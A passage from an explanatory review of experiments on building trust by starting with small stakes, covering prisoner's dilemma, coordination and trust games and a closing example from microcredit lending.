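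Most of the gain comes from the small first period. When 60% of the stakes were in the second period, cooperation added about 8.8 tokens to the pair's earnings in the first period but only 3.8 in the second. The cooperation rate in the second period was 16%, barely higher than in games where only one period counted. Among games with something at stake in both periods, there were 232 in which both players cooperated in the first period. In the second period of those games, both cooperated again in only 26 and both defected in 127.

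Many players also cooperated because little was at stake. No one can gain from a good reputation in the second period, since the partners never meet again. Yet the cooperation rate in that period was 38% when it carried a tenth of the stakes and 8% when it carried nine tenths. In the basic model, an agent's temptation grows in proportion to the stake, so the size of the stake alone doesn't affect behaviour in a last period. In the experiment it apparently did, which is another reason not to infer much from good behaviour at small stakes.

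Participants earned small amounts throughout, between $7 and $24 for less than an hour. Andreoni and Samuelson found no significant difference in behaviour between sessions paying two cents a token and sessions paying six. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what people would do if they could take a year's salary.

### Coordination without a motive to betray

Cooperation can survive at high stakes if nobody gains by betraying the others. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this with 256 participants in Beijing, in groups of four. In each period, everyone had 20 points and contributed either a fixed stake or nothing. If all four contributed, each gained the stake. Otherwise, those who contributed lost it.

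Whatever the stake, a player does best to contribute if he thinks there is at least a one-half chance that the other three will all contribute. So the players are uncertain about what the others will do, whereas a principal is uncertain about whether the agent wants to betray her. The players also didn't know how large later stakes would be, so they couldn't plan to wait for them.

Ye and colleagues compared three schedules, each with 18 groups. One set the stake at 14 for all twelve periods. Another kept it at 2 for six periods and then raised it directly to 14. The gradual schedule raised it from 2 to 12 in steps of 2, then kept it at 14 for the last six periods. (Ten further groups faced the high stake throughout but received a larger fee for showing up, and they did only slightly better than the others who started at 14.)

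In the last period, all four members contributed in 11 of the 18 gradual groups, 6 of the groups whose stake had jumped, and 3 of those that had started at 14. The gradual groups and the groups whose stake later jumped had done about equally well at low stakes, with success rates of around 70%. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the success rate fell to 33%, compared with 67% in the gradual groups in the same period. Only about 15% of players stopped contributing at the jump, but one was enough to make a group fail, and groups that failed rarely recovered.

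Ye and colleagues attribute this to what players learn about each other. Success at one stake makes a player confident that the others will contribute at a slightly higher stake, but not necessarily at a much higher one. In a smaller experiment with 24 participants, they asked about players' expectations of each other, which generally changed with the results as this explanation predicts.

Players' confidence was mostly specific to their group. After twelve periods, Ye and colleagues reshuffled everyone into new groups that played at the high stake. Players from gradual groups contributed 86% of the time in the first period, compared with 74% for the rest, but the difference disappeared by the second period.

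These results are encouraging for a manager whose team members want to succeed together but doubt each other. They don't show that she can tell whether one of them is disloyal, because no player in the game has a reason to be.

### Whether people choose to start small

In the experiments above, the experimenters set the stakes. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) repeated the two-period prisoner's dilemma but let the players choose how to split the stakes between the periods. Each partner asked for a split, and the computer picked one of the two requests at random. Forty-four students played 20 games each, and another 22 played 40 games each.

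Most players did not start small at first. In the first six of the 20 games, 61% usually asked for larger stakes in the first period and 36% in the second. By the last six games, 54% usually asked to start small. In the longer session, this share rose from 45% to 64%. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that players find the best split, but the typical request was still slightly below it after 40 games. A principal dealing with her first agent will have had less practice than these players.

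In the last ten of the 20 games, pairs who chose the splits themselves earned about 10% (2.5 tokens) more than pairs in the earlier experiment with imposed splits. About half of this difference remains after controlling for the splits they chose, and that remainder is not statistically significant under the paper's most cautious calculation.

One explanation is that a player learns something about his partner from the split his partner requests. A player who sees a split he didn't ask for knows that his partner chose it. Players who had asked for an extreme split were 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate if they knew that their partner had chosen a different extreme split than if they got their own. Requests for moderate splits seemed to encourage cooperation in the later games, but this effect was not significant. In Atakan and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent who sets the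 stakes reveals nothing by his choice.

### When starting small reduces joint payoffs

In an earlier study, *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues (2008) let one player invest in another in increasing steps, and compared this with a single investment, decreasing investments and investments of any size. They describe their results as mixed.

Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, explain why the results might depend on the situation. They study a relationship with no fixed end, in which a principal can place low, medium or high trust in an agent each period. The open end is useful because a known end, as in the two- and three-period experiments, makes it harder to reward an agent with growing trust.

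If the principal places no trust in the agent, she gets 24 and he gets 15. In the baseline version, the other payoffs are these:

| Trust | If he cooperates | If he betrays her | Chance of cooperation she needs in a single period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | She gets 32, he gets 22 | She gets 20, he gets 42 | 33% |
| Medium | She gets 44, he gets 36 | She gets 12, he gets 72 | 38% |
| High | She gets 56, he gets 42 | She gets 0, he gets 80 | 43% |

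The last column follows from the single-period rule. As trust rises, her possible loss grows faster than her possible gain, so low trust can be worthwhile when high trust is not. The basic model lacks this reason to start small because its threshold is the same at every stake.

Kartal and colleagues compare this game with one in which the principal must choose between high trust and none. In theory, the extra options never hurt her. But if she would have risked high trust anyway, starting small delays the agent's larger payoffs, and their combined payoff may be lower.

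The comparison had four versions, which differed in the principal's payoffs and the chance that an agent was trustworthy. Some of the agents were computers following a fixed rule. When principals had all the options, most of their behaviour fell into six patterns. The most common was the predicted one of starting low and raising trust after cooperation. Principals who followed this pattern also earned more than those who behaved differently.

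Gradual trust raised joint payoffs in only one of the four versions. In that version, some computers always betrayed the principal and she gained relatively little from cooperation, so many principals who had to choose between high trust and no trust chose no trust. In the other three, most principals were willing to place high trust at once, and being able to start small either made no difference to joint payoffs or reduced them.

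This doesn't mean those principals should have trusted more, because joint payoffs include what an agent gains by betrayal. In the baseline version, joint payoffs are 80 when the agent betrays high trust but only 54 when he cooperates at low trust. The result matters more to a principal who also cares about the agent's welfare.

Kartal and colleagues give the example of non-profit microcredit lenders, which often begin with very small loans and offer larger ones to borrowers who repay. Critics argue that the first loans are too small to help. The practice is common, but that doesn't show that lenders are learning which borrowers are honest. A dishonest borrower may repay to get a larger loan, and an honest one may default because his business has failed.

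Ordinary repayment records can't easily show whether borrowers who repay small loans are reliable or are waiting to default on larger ones. Kartal and colleagues propose that researchers vary how quickly loans grow. If a lender randomly assigned similar borrowers to slow and fast schedules, the theory predicts more early defaults under the slow schedule and more defaults on large loans under the fast one. This difference in timing would be better evidence that some borrowers were waiting than a high repayment rate on small loans would be.
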